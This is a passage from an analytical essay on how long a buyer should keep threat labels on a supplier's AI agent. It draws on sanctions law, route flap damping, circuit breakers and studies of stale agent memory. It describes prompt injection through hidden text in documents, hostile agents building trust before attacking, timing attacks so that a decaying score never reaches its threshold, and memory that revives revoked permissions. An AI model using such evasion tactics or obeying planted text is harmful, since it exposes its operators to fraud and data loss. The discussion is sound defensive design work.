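A procedure that depends on petitions also does not help people who never file one. The office had accepted only 111 petitions by September 2024, and none in the previous six months. The Ombudsperson suspects that many listed people do not know the office exists. In the two cases that ended during those six months, seven states did not respond to the office.

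The procedure still has no independent court, and the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism reported that it is often criticized for this. The Ombudsperson covers only this one list. Requests about other UN lists go to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which had received 124 requests by March 2024, according to United Nations figures.

The Ombudsperson's mandate ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report, a research organisation. If Council members fail to agree on a renewal, the office will close and the listings will remain. The EU chose the opposite default when it began listing people over Ukraine in March 2014. It gave those listings six-month terms, so that disagreement among member states would end them. The UN committee still removes names from its list, and took off three entries on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26,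 2026* (2026).

### Which reasons apply to software

Four reasons for time limits recur in these rules. First, evidence deteriorates, which is the usual argument for limitation periods. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1944 of claims left "until evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". Second, people and companies cannot plan if any old dispute may return. Third, people reform, which is the main argument for spent convictions. Fourth, a power used without hearing the other side may be used wrongly, so its use should be brief.

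| Reason | Person | Company | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof deteriorates | Yes | Partly; files survive, but staff leave | Little, if the buyer keeps complete logs |
| The party needs to plan | Yes | Yes, for example to buy insurance or sell the business | No, but its operator does |
| The party may reform | Yes, usually gradually | Yes, through new managers or owners | Only if someone changes or replaces it, or the data it relies on |
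| Power used without a hearing should be brief | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the operator answering for the agent |

The argument from lost proof concerns what happened on 10 May. An exact copy of the message will be as good in ten years as it is now, but it will not show why the agent sent it, and the supplier may no longer be able to run the old model to find out. The fading of evidence described earlier instead concerns how the agent behaves today.

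The comparison with people is weakest on reform, because a program does not mature with age, though its operator can repair it in an evening. A long fixed term can therefore be too short for an agent left unrepaired and far too long for a repaired one. Seven years also covers many generations of AI models, so by then the restricted agent would share little more than a name with the original.

The supplier also has to plan, because it must hire staff and buy metal. The buyer therefore has a reason to announce an end date even when the agent itself can have no use for one.

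The objection to long restrictions without a hearing carries over best, because it depends on how likely the buyer is to be wrong, not on what the counterparty is. It arguably supports even shorter terms for software, because a supplier can often send its logs within hours, while a court needs days to find a judge and bring in the lawyers.

Most of these rules bind courts, governments, employers or large platforms, whose decisions are hard to escape. A private buyer is usually free to stop dealing with a supplier for no reason. The case for a fair procedure is stronger if the buyer is the supplier's main customer, or if hundreds of companies rely on the same warning.

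### Less process and shorter terms

If power used without a hearing should be brief, a status that starts with less process should end sooner, and whoever wants to renew it should have more to prove. The rules follow this pattern only in part:

| Status | What happens before it starts | How long it lasts | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a civilian's protection | The attacker makes a judgment | Until the act ends, on the ICRC's reading | The civilian fights again |
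| Temporary restraining order | A judge considers one side's evidence | Up to 14 days | The court finds good cause, or the other side consents |
| Platform suspension | The platform gives a warning | A "reasonable period" | The platform decides again |
| Unpaid debt on a credit report | A creditor reports it | Seven years, starting 180 days after the missed payments began | Nothing |
| Criminal record in England | A court convicts | From 12 months to life | A further conviction |
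| UN sanctions listing | A committee decides without a hearing | No limit | Nobody has to act |

Restraining orders best fit the pattern of an adverse status lasting longer after a fuller hearing. An order issued after hearing only one side lasts two weeks, while a preliminary injunction issued after both sides have had a hearing can last until the end of the case. British criminal records follow the same pattern for minor penalties, since a caution given without a trial is spent at once and even a court fine takes a year to be spent.

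Credit reports fit this pattern poorly. An unpaid account can stay on a report for seven years based on a creditor's claim, though the borrower can dispute it. A court's civil judgment generally stays for the same seven years. Congress may have cared more about how long old debts are useful to lenders than about how each entry was established. Limitation periods fall outside the pattern because they run before any process has begun.

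The UN list is the clearest exception, with severe effects, no hearing and no end date. It is also the one that courts and the Security Council have had to correct. The 2011 change put the burden on those who want to keep a name listed, since all 15 members must now agree to keep it against the Ombudsperson's advice, but this applies only after the listed person has filed a petition. The pattern therefore describes the law only loosely, and works better as a test of whether a rule is fair.

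Severity also affects how long a status lasts. The only status in the table that permits killing has the shortest term, while a mark on a credit report, which is milder, lasts longer. The buyer could likewise let a light check last longer than a complete block based on the same evidence.

For the message of 10 May, the buyer might impose a three-day restriction based on the scanner's alert. An employee who has read the message could extend it to 14 days by giving a written reason. Any further extension should require the supplier's answer, or proof that the supplier had a fair chance to answer. The same alert should not count as new evidence for each extension. After that, the buyer can rely on its own estimate of the risk, which in the earlier example kept the checks in place until 27 September.

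## How a temporary label becomes permanent

The buyer may plan to end its extra checks on 27 September but still treat the supplier as hostile two years later, even though no one decided that it should. It may have learned nothing new about the supplier because it stopped dealing with it. Other companies may hold copies of the warning, or the purchasing agent may still read an old entry in its memory. The label may even apply to a company that did nothing wrong, because the internet address it names now belongs to someone else.

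### Refusal stops the evidence

People and organisations tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. If a buyer's first impression of a supplier is too good, later dealings correct it, but an impression that is too bad persists because the buyer stops dealing with that supplier.

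Suppose a supplier's deliveries are equally likely to be early, which scores +1, or late, which scores −1. Its true average score is zero. A buyer places one order and, if it arrives early, places three more. The buyer's final estimate is the average score of all the deliveries it has seen.

| Further orders after a late first delivery | Average estimate if the first was late | Average estimate if the first was early | Overall average |
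|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| One | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Three | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The buyer calculates correctly in every row, but it is too pessimistic on average unless it keeps dealing as much after bad news as after good. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to cases like the second row, where the learner uses an option less without giving it up. A partial restriction therefore also distorts the buyer's view, though less than a complete block does.

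With threat statuses, these mistakes accumulate. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless agents each month and a buyer blocks them permanently, the buyer will have blocked 11% of its harmless suppliers after one year and 45% after five. Nothing in its records will show that any of these blocks was a mistake.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a rule that can make an agent's removal from a team permanent. Software checks each agent's messages and removes the agent if it flags more than 80% of them over the last 20 queries. In the tests, the rule caught every malicious agent and removed no harmless ones when there was no attack. But a removed agent sends no more messages, so its share of flagged messages can never fall. A reputation score that fades only when new reports arrive can get stuck in a similar way.

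A refusal can also make the next decision harder. In the formal model in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), each opportunity a decision-maker accepts gives it more precise information for judging the next one, while each rejection returns its information to a baseline. A buyer that turns the supplier down in June would have less information in July than if it had accepted.

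An agent can also give itself a lasting label through its notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent wrote in its memory file that its "Place" action could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead. The belief was false, but an agent that always throws blocks learns little about placing them. When the researchers erased the belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

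Statisticians call this missing evidence the selective labels problem. A court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed comparing lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases. The defendants released by lenient judges show what some of those jailed by stricter judges would have done. A large buyer could compare its purchasing teams in the same way. If one team lifts restrictions after 30 days and another after 90, the first team's incidents show what the second would have risked by lifting them sooner. A buyer with only one team has to arrange trial dealings to get that evidence.

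### Copies outlive the original

Suppose the buyer warns five other customers about the supplier on 11 May, then clears the supplier in September and sends all five a correction. If each customer independently has a 90% chance of acting on the correction, the chance that all five do is 59%. With 20 customers, it is 12%. Some of them may also have passed the warning to companies the buyer has never heard of.

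Copying also strips out detail. The buyer's entry might record one suspicious message, an unknown cause and a review date, while a copy records only that the supplier's agent is malicious. Whoever reads the copy cannot tell when to delete it or whom to ask. US background-check companies have kept reporting convictions that courts had already expunged, because their databases held older copies of the court files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance warning them about this in 2024 and withdrew it a year later. In the EU, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That duty applies to data about people, so a supplier that is a company generally could not rely on it.

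Several copies of one warning can look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose 5% of agents are hostile, and a hostile agent is four times as likely as a harmless one to prompt a warning. One warning raises the probability of hostility to 17%, and three independent warnings raise it to 77%. If two of the three repeat the first, the probability is still 17%. In October, the buyer could even receive a copy of its own warning and restrict the supplier again because of it.

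Some agent systems are designed to strengthen warnings over time. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) gives a team of search agents a shared "failure memory", which stores each failure's type and scope, advice, a count and the date it last occurred. Each repeat strengthens the advice not to retry, and the system can carry reports on failed runs into the memory for related tasks. This saves effort when a source is useless, but the record has no field for an end date. A website that was down for an afternoon could stay in the memory long after its owner had repaired it.

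Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how repetition can revive a status that has ended. One language model kept a memory of who was allowed to do what as an organisation's rules changed, and a second model acted on requests using only that memory. In one experiment, the histories differed only in how often people repeated an old permission after a newer one had replaced it. These people had no authority to restore the old permission. The memory wrongly authorised 0.5% of forbidden requests with no repeats, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. An old warning quoted in a colleague's email might revive a lifted restriction in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

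When the researchers fed the agent's log of its own decisions back into its memory for three rounds, the models created 171 permission entries based only on that log, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral. The larger effect was that fewer legitimate requests went through. Their share ended 14.3 percentage points below the comparison group's, and the memories in the cybersecurity tasks had lost genuine permissions. Cerruti and colleagues could not identify which log lines caused the loss.

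### The address passes to someone else

Many security systems attach a label to an internet address, which does not reliably identify one user. Providers often put many customers behind one public address or reassign an address from one customer to another. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes a case in which user A's misbehavior puts an address on a blocklist, user B later receives that address, and websites block B. The usual advice to B is to get a new address, which may be impossible or too expensive.

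In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) searched 151 public blocklists for reused addresses, either shared by several users or reassigned from one to another. They identified shared addresses by crawling BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and reassigned ones from the logs of a worldwide set of measurement devices. Between 53% and 60% of the lists contained reused addresses, which accounted for about 30,600 to 45,100 listings. A listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, and for up to 44 days.

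These figures may undercount the users who share an address, because the two methods miss people who don't use BitTorrent and networks without a measurement device. The figures could also overstate the harm, since a listing harms nobody until a website or network acts on it. According to APNIC's account, 70% of 65 surveyed network operators typically used blocklists they had curated themselves, and an innocent user is unlikely to find an entry on a private list.

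Address leasing has since made the problem worse. Attackers can rent a block of IP addresses and leave once it is blocklisted, so the next tenant inherits the listing. In February 2025, blocklists were 2.89 times as likely to flag leased blocks as other blocks. That figure combines real abuse with listings inherited from earlier tenants.

Suppose the supplier's agent runs on a cloud service that sends the traffic of 500 companies through one address. If the buyer blocks that address, it also restricts the other 499 companies, which never wrote to it, and the supplier can escape the block by changing hosts. Similarly, a new owner who registers an expired web domain or marketplace name can inherit the previous owner's label. So a label on an address should last only days, and the buyer should record when it last confirmed who was using the address. A label on a company whose identity the buyer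 has checked can safely last longer.

### The agent's memory keeps the old entry

A purchasing agent's long-term memory is mostly text that software stores and later adds to the model's prompt. This text does not expire on its own. Researchers have built several tests of whether agents notice outdated memories, but nearly all of these tests involve facts about a user.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. A user says that they cycle to work, for example, and months later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario comes with three kinds of probe. The strongest existing model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got these results:

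| Kind of probe | Example | New remark concerns the same fact | New remark affects the fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution: asks directly about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Premise resistance: takes the old fact for granted | Plan the bike's maintenance, since the user rides daily | 30% | 14% |
| Implicit policy adaptation: needs the new fact but mentions neither | Suggest how to commute this week | 71% | 55% |

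Its average was 55.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. Google has released newer models since. The second row is the most worrying for the buyer. An employee who missed the news in September might ask the purchasing agent to find another source, saying the supplier's agent is compromised. The purchasing agent might comply even if it would answer correctly when asked about the supplier's status.

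Retrieval was only part of the problem. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time on the first two kinds of probe, but usually ranked the old evidence first. When new evidence arrived, it marked only 3.3% of the outdated entries it recalled as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether old entries still hold when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. The prototype scored 68.0%, while its underlying model scored 8.7% alone. It improved on that model on all three kinds of probe, especially the first two, but did worse than Gemini on the third.

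Agents also lose updates when they rely on their own notes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested models on conversations in which a fact changed. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions correctly with the whole conversation in view and 77% when it had to rely on its own short notes. In a test of only 25 questions, an older and smaller model's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the conversation grew 24 times longer, and 24 times more space for notes did not help. Many of the errors occurred because the notes no longer contained the fact at all, so an agent could just as easily forget a threat status that should still apply. Patel also reports that OpenAI scores its own memory feature at 75.1% for updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024.

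An agent can apply a memory to a question it has no bearing on, even when the memory is current. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. The median model let memories from one area of life affect its answer to an unrelated question in 53% of cases, and deferred to a user's stored beliefs in 97% of cases that called for an objective answer. These rates overstate everyday failure, because the researchers searched for scenarios that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was wrong. In the buyer's case, the agent would make an error like the first if it let an old note about a hostile message affect how it judged the supplier's prices.

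Making the memory search stricter keeps out unwanted memories but also blocks ones the agent needs. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording closely matched the question, intrusions fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a memory that mattered rose from 20% to 97%. A buyer that relied on such a filter would stop old warnings from spreading but would also miss most of its current ones.

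Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that counts both errors. Let P be the share of required current facts that an answer includes, and F the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. The score is

max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

where λ is the outdated facts' share of everything the question checks. If an answer includes all three current facts about a supplier but also relies on the one outdated warning, λ is 1/4 and the score is 0.75. An ordinary recall test would award full marks. Four language models and six memory systems often reused invalid memories in the researchers' tests.

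### From users' facts to threat labels

None of these four studies involved a hostile party, and they mostly tested unannounced changes. The end of a restriction can be announced, which should make it easier for a model to recognize. Frontier models scored 100% in Patel's trials when the conversation contained a plain update. But a model might be more reluctant to drop a warning than an old home address, and the studies did not measure that.

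In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested explicitly revoked company rules. They loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement. Two of the set-ups, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with one setting changed, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the current one. Agents then took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. An instruction to ignore outdated policies lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text didn't indicate which policy was outdated. A filter that removed revoked records before the model saw them lowered the rate to zero.

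The filter depends on a correct mark. When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary prose, three of the five systems never recorded the revocation. Another system, Zep, recorded it in six of nine scenarios but returned the text without the mark. The revoked policies in this study were too permissive and an expired threat label is too strict, but the software would fail in the same way. Shen and colleagues think the old policies ranked higher partly because their wording was more absolute ("must be blocked" rather than "are monitored"). Warnings also tend to be worded more absolutely than the notes that lift them.

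Agents also check less once they have experience. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed a detail of a tool, such as which number meant the highest priority, without telling agents that had already used it. When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Experienced agents searched the documentation first in at most 6% of runs. Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a memory of a constraint that no longer applied. Agents that could use only two of their six actions to verify it rarely looked at the source record, while those that could use four did so in 88.7% of cases. An inherited threat label is much like an inherited constraint, so the result suggests that a purchasing agent under time pressure will obey the label without checking it.

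For suspicion of another agent, the most direct test is Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*. Three copies of a model and one scripted teammate played repeated games in which they had to assemble a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, and submitting a wrong password was fatal to the agent that did so. The table gives the number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed in the first game only |
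|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |

After one early failure followed by ten reliable games, GPT-5.1 checked almost three times as often as it otherwise would have, and Gemini more than four times as often. Sonnet's total number of checks was unaffected. Two failures in a row had a longer effect than two spread apart, even though the second of the spread failures was more recent. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed when the failures were in a row, compared with 24% when they were spread apart. Claude models also rechecked teammates that had never made a mistake.

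The models did become less suspicious as the games went on, though slowly. They could also keep checking their teammate, which a buyer can't do with a supplier it has blocked. The games were simple, each condition had five to ten runs, and the teammate was unreliable, not malicious. None of these studies gave an agent a threat status for a counterparty, lifted it, and then measured how the agent treated that counterparty. A buyer could run that test on its own purchasing agent in an afternoon. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works in their survey of agent memory dealt with authority.

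### Who gains and loses when a record disappears

The simplest way to deal with old labels is to delete them, and studies of people's records show the effects. In 2020 J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr published a study of expungement in Michigan, where people could ask a judge to clear an old conviction after five years. Within a year of expungement, recipients' wages were about 22% higher than their earlier wage trend predicted, mainly because people with little or no work found jobs. About 4% of recipients were convicted of another crime within five years.

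Those recipients had chosen to apply and had satisfied a judge, so clearing everyone's record might produce smaller gains and more new convictions. But only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. If a label ends only when someone applies to have it removed, most people who could have it removed will keep it, as with the UN sanctions list. Michigan began clearing many convictions automatically in 2023.

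David Musto (2004) found that when bankruptcies dropped off US credit reports after ten years, the former bankrupts' credit scores jumped and banks gave them more cards with higher limits. They later defaulted more often than their new scores had predicted, so the deleted information had still been useful and lenders bore the cost of losing it.

Removing defaults from credit records can also hurt other borrowers. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Andres Liberman and colleagues found that people who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer people with short credit histories and no defaults had some of the largest rises in predicted risk, because lenders could no longer tell them from people who had defaulted.

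The same could happen among suppliers. Suppose ten of the buyer's 100 suppliers have a bad record and a 20% chance of being hostile, and the other 90 have a 3% chance. If the buyer deletes all records, every supplier looks 4.7% likely to be hostile, and a buyer that restricts anyone above 4% would restrict all 100. If it waits until the risk from the ten has fallen to 4%, the average is 3.1% and deletion harms no supplier. The buyer therefore does best to delete a record once it has stopped predicting much. Deleting it earlier shifts the burden onto suppliers that have always behaved well, especially new ones with no history to show.

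### The case for a long memory

Some threats are too rare to show up in a short record. Suppose a hostile supplier never reforms and has a 20% chance of attacking in any year. A year without an attack then lowers the odds that the supplier is hostile by only a fifth. A buyer who starts out 90% sure of hostility would need almost 20 such years to get down to 10%. If one attack could ruin the buyer, a few months without one are a poor reason to disregard the last attack.

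Repeat attackers benefit most from deletion. If the buyer erases incidents after six months and a supplier's agent sends a hostile message every seven months, the buyer never has more than one incident on file, so each looks like an isolated fault. Ramanathan (2020), in *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection*, similarly argues that historical blocklist data can catch internet addresses that resume malicious activity.

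*DART* (2026) describes a simulated team of AI agents in which three malicious members did some honest work to build trust, and won 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds. The system excluded one in round 32. The other two were honest often enough that their scores fell more slowly, and they lasted until rounds 41 and 50. After their exclusion, the team's success rate recovered to 99.8%. This result supports lasting exclusion of agents that stay malicious. Because nobody repaired these three, it doesn't measure what a team loses by excluding a repaired agent.

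Keeping a record for a long time can also help the supplier. If the buyer deletes everything in September and another company forwards the old warning in October, the buyer cannot recognise it. If the incident and its outcome are still on file, the buyer can match the warning to the message of 10 May and see that it has already dealt with the incident.

These are good reasons to keep the record, but much weaker reasons to let the purchasing agent read it every day. The buyer can store the incident with its date, source and end date in a database that ordinary purchasing decisions do not search. Software would leave expired entries out of the agent's prompt by checking their status rather than comparing their wording. Checking status worked in all 1,620 of Shen and colleagues' trials. If a new incident or warning arrives, an investigator can open the whole history. A few actions could ruin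 the buyer, such as changing where large payments go. The buyer can require a second check from every supplier for those actions, so it does not need a permanent label on this one.

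## Returning a counterparty to default treatment

Suppose the buyer lifts its extra checks on 27 September, when it estimates a 10% risk that the supplier's agent is hostile. The next day the agent sends a garbled invoice. The fault is probably harmless, but it raises the estimate to 11%. If the buyer uses the same threshold for lifting and restoring checks, they come back for about nine days, and another odd message in October could start them again. The supplier can't plan around such frequent changes.

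### Separate thresholds

The buyer can avoid this switching back and forth by imposing the restriction above, say, 15% and lifting it only below 10%. Between those levels, the current treatment continues, so the garbled invoice doesn't change it.

If trusting a hostile agent costs €900 a day and restricting a harmless one costs €100, then at an upper threshold of 15% risk, trust costs an average of €135 a day and restriction €85. The gap between the thresholds can therefore cost the buyer up to €50 a day. With an upper threshold of 30%, it could cost up to €200, so the gap should be just wide enough to keep ordinary noise in the risk estimate from changing how the buyer treats the agent.

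Internet routers have used paired thresholds since the 1990s. Routers exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A route "flaps" when it keeps disappearing and returning, and each change makes work for other routers. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a method meant to reduce this work without delaying routes that are generally stable. A router adds to a route's penalty at each change and lets the penalty decay over time. It stops using the route when the penalty passes one threshold and resumes when the penalty falls below a lower one.

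On Cisco's default settings, a withdrawn route earns a penalty of 1,000. Suppression starts at 2,000 and ends at 750, and the penalty halves every 15 minutes. The wait is therefore

15 × log₂(penalty / 750) minutes

A penalty of 3,000 takes 30 minutes to clear. Even a route whose penalty barely reaches 2,000 stays out of use for about 21 minutes, whereas with a single threshold it would return almost at once.

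Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that the scheme could greatly delay the recovery of relatively stable routes. When a link fails, nearby routers try the other paths they know and announce each in turn, many of which are also dead. A well-connected site has more such paths, so one failure produces more announcements. Cisco's routers add 500 to a route's penalty for each change of path and 1,000 for a withdrawal. Three changes and a withdrawal bring the penalty to 2,500, enough to suppress the route for 26 minutes after a single fault. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently.

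Many operators turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, proposed higher thresholds instead, based on a week of measurements in 2010:

| Suppression threshold | Routes suppressed | Share of all routes | Update messages left, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 89% |

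They recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. Raising it from 2,000 to 6,000 spares nine in ten of the suppressed routes but loses more than half of the reduction in messages. That seems a fair trade, given that just 3% of routes caused 36% of the messages. Yet the standard told manufacturers to leave their defaults unchanged to avoid breaking existing networks. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, had likewise worried that new defaults might surprise people who relied on the old ones. An operator who never changes the settings therefore keeps a threshold that the standard describes as too aggressive.

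The buyer could repeat the original mistake by counting alerts instead of incidents. If the supplier's agent quotes one infected document in five message threads, the scanner may raise five alerts about one fault, and the suppliers that do the most business will get the worst scores. The buyer can also copy the test mode that Pelsser and colleagues describe, in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. They warn, too, that an attacker can fake flaps to get a victim's route suppressed. A competitor could similarly get the supplier restricted by slipping hidden text into documents that the supplier's agent forwards, so automatic counts should trigger only short, mild restrictions.

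### Trial dealings

The buyer applies a threshold to an estimate, and needs further dealings with the counterparty to improve that estimate. Programmers use a circuit breaker to resume contact in small steps when one program depends on another that has stopped responding. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and software counts the failures. After a set number of failures in a set time, the breaker opens and rejects every request. When a timer runs out, it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. In Microsoft's description of the pattern, a set number of consecutive successes closes the breaker, while one failure reopens it and resets the count.

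*Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says later calls should not extend the timeout. Without that rule, a supplier's agent that automatically retried every hour would extend its own restriction forever. The guide also recommends letting administrators open or close the breaker by hand.

A half-open state suits the buyer well, because it allows something between blocking the supplier and trusting it. But programmers designed circuit breakers for faults. A broken payment service does not behave well during the test in order to fail later, and a hostile agent might. The buyer therefore has to assume that any trial dealing could go wrong and limit the damage in advance:

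worst loss = k × v

Here v is the most one trial order can cost, and k is the number of orders that may be open before the buyer learns that one has failed. Suppose the buyer can afford to lose €4,000. If it places an order every day and needs five days to inspect each delivery, five orders are open at once and each can cost at most €800. If it waits for each result before ordering again, each order can cost up to €4,000, but the trial takes longer.

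Hidden instructions in a trial message might make the purchasing agent pay a stranger or send out the forecasts, so the buyer risks more than the price of the order. The buyer should run the trial through a separate copy of the agent that cannot read the forecasts or change payment details, and whose account holds only the trial money. Without those limits, the loss could exceed €4,000.

A trial must also give a hostile agent enough temptation to misbehave. Suppose the buyer starts with a 34% risk that the agent is hostile and updates it after each clean order, as it did for clean days. If a hostile agent reveals itself in one order out of five, seven clean orders bring the risk below 10%. If it does so in one out of 20, the buyer needs 30. An attacker waiting for a €20,000 order may never misbehave over €50, in which case no number of €50 orders would reveal it.

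### Time, repair, review and appeal

A trial can follow any of four events:

| What brings the supplier back | What the supplier must do | Where it goes wrong | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nothing | The date comes too late for a repaired agent and too early for an unrepaired one | Weak suspicions, and as an outer limit for all others |
| Proof of repair | Show that the fault is gone | A repair says little about the supplier's intentions, and the supplier may run a different agent from the one it showed | Intrusions and technical faults |
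| Review | Nothing | The reviewer is busy and postpones it | Serious cases with an unclear cause |
| Appeal | Explain why the restriction is wrong or no longer needed | Suppliers without staff or knowledge of the procedure never file one | False alarms and mistaken identity |

I would not choose among them.

The date can be the latest point at which the restriction ends, with repair, review or appeal ending it sooner. The buyer must also decide what happens if a reviewer misses a deadline. Lifting the restriction could be dangerous and continuing it would reward the delay, so a missed deadline should start a trial period.

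Proof of repair works best when the buyer can test the repair. The buyer might send the supplier's agent a harmless document containing hidden text and see whether the agent passes the text on. The contract should require the supplier to report any later change to the agent, because the test covers only the version tested.

An appeal has to involve the operator of the supplier's agent. If an intruder controls that agent, a notice sent to it reaches the intruder, who can delete it or write the reply. The two companies should therefore exchange the names of human contacts when they start doing business. The notice should state what the agent did and when, what restriction was imposed, and when it ends, so that the supplier has something definite to answer. Someone other than the employee who imposed the restriction should decide the appeal. The purchasing agent should not read the appeal, since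 it comes from a suspected attacker and could contain hidden instructions. To prevent a flood of identical appeals, the buyer can require new evidence for each one after the first.

### Waiting out the clock

A hostile supplier that knows the end date can simply wait for it. It can also alternate good and bad conduct so that it never reaches the threshold. Route flap damping shows how much room a fading score leaves. If a route fails every T minutes and each failure adds 1,000, the penalty levels off at a peak of

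1,000 / (1 − 2^(−T/15))

If the route fails once every 16 minutes, or 90 times a day, its penalty peaks at 1,913 and never reaches 2,000. At the recommended threshold of 6,000, it can fail every four minutes. This is acceptable for routers, which only need to control the volume of messages, but not for a buyer who could be attacked in every half-life.

Restricting a supplier for longer after each repeat attack reduces the number of attacks. Suppose a supplier attacks as soon as each restriction ends. It attacks 27 times in a year if every restriction lasts 14 days, but only five times if the first lasts 14 days and each later one is twice as long as the last. The count of past attacks must fade much more slowly than the score, or it will drop too far between attacks for the terms to keep doubling. Only confirmed attacks should count, since otherwise false alarms would give a busy supplier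 longer and longer terms.

Doubling doesn't limit the size of the next attack, so the buyer also needs order limits that rise slowly. Suppose the largest permitted order starts at €500 and rises after every clean order until it reaches €20,000. The buyer saves 5% on each honest order compared with buying elsewhere, and loses the full value of one order in an attack.

| How the limit rises | Order at which it reaches €20,000 | Savings by then | Net loss if the supplier attacks on that order |
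|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles | 7th | €1,575 | €18,425 |
| By €500 | 40th | €19,500 | €500 |

With steps of €500, the worst moment for an attack is the 20th or 21st order, when the buyer ends up €5,250 behind. With doubling, it is the 7th order, and the buyer would need 19 honest orders at the full €20,000 before its savings covered the loss. The slow rise doesn't expose a patient attacker, but the buyer's savings on the attacker's earlier honest orders offset much of the damage. The buyer should apply the same limits to every new supplier, so that they are part of its default treatment and a reinstated supplier gains nothing by returning under a new name.

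This arithmetic fails when an attack can cost more than the order, as with changing the bank details for large payments or giving an outsider administrative access. For a list of such acts, a person should decide every time, however good the supplier's history, and should also decide whether to reinstate a supplier whose agent has attempted one of them. The list has to stay short so that approvers keep reading the requests.

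### How deployed products loosen access

Software companies have worked more on tightening access than on restoring it. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that score the risk of each AI agent in a company and cut the agent's access as the score rises. Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026) presented them as a way to contain risk and adapt protection continuously. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), an agent might lose the power to change data but still be able to read it, or need a person's approval for consequential actions. At the highest risk levels, the company could isolate or stop the agent. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) adds that the controls can narrow an agent's reach and end temporary rights early. The controls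 were still in private preview in October.

Microsoft built these controls for a company's own agents. The buyer could use them on its purchasing agent if the hidden text had misled it, but not on software the supplier runs. The graded responses are still a useful model, because a restriction that still allows reading lets the buyer keep watching.

EconoTimes describes how an agent loses access but not how it regains it, though a score that updates continuously can presumably fall as well as rise. According to Microsoft's documentation for its existing reports on risky agents, as of May 2026, an administrator can confirm that an agent is safe, which sets its risk level to none, or dismiss the risk. Both require someone to act, and the documentation mentions no date on which a risk expires by itself.

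The "Confirm safe" button is for false alarms, and it teaches the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss" is for a risk that is no longer relevant, or for real but harmless activity, and the system goes on flagging anything similar. Microsoft gives the example, for sign-ins, of a planned security test. If the buyer used such a system for suppliers, "Dismiss" would be the right choice for a repaired supplier, because an employee who marked it "safe" might cause the scanner to let the next hidden instruction through.

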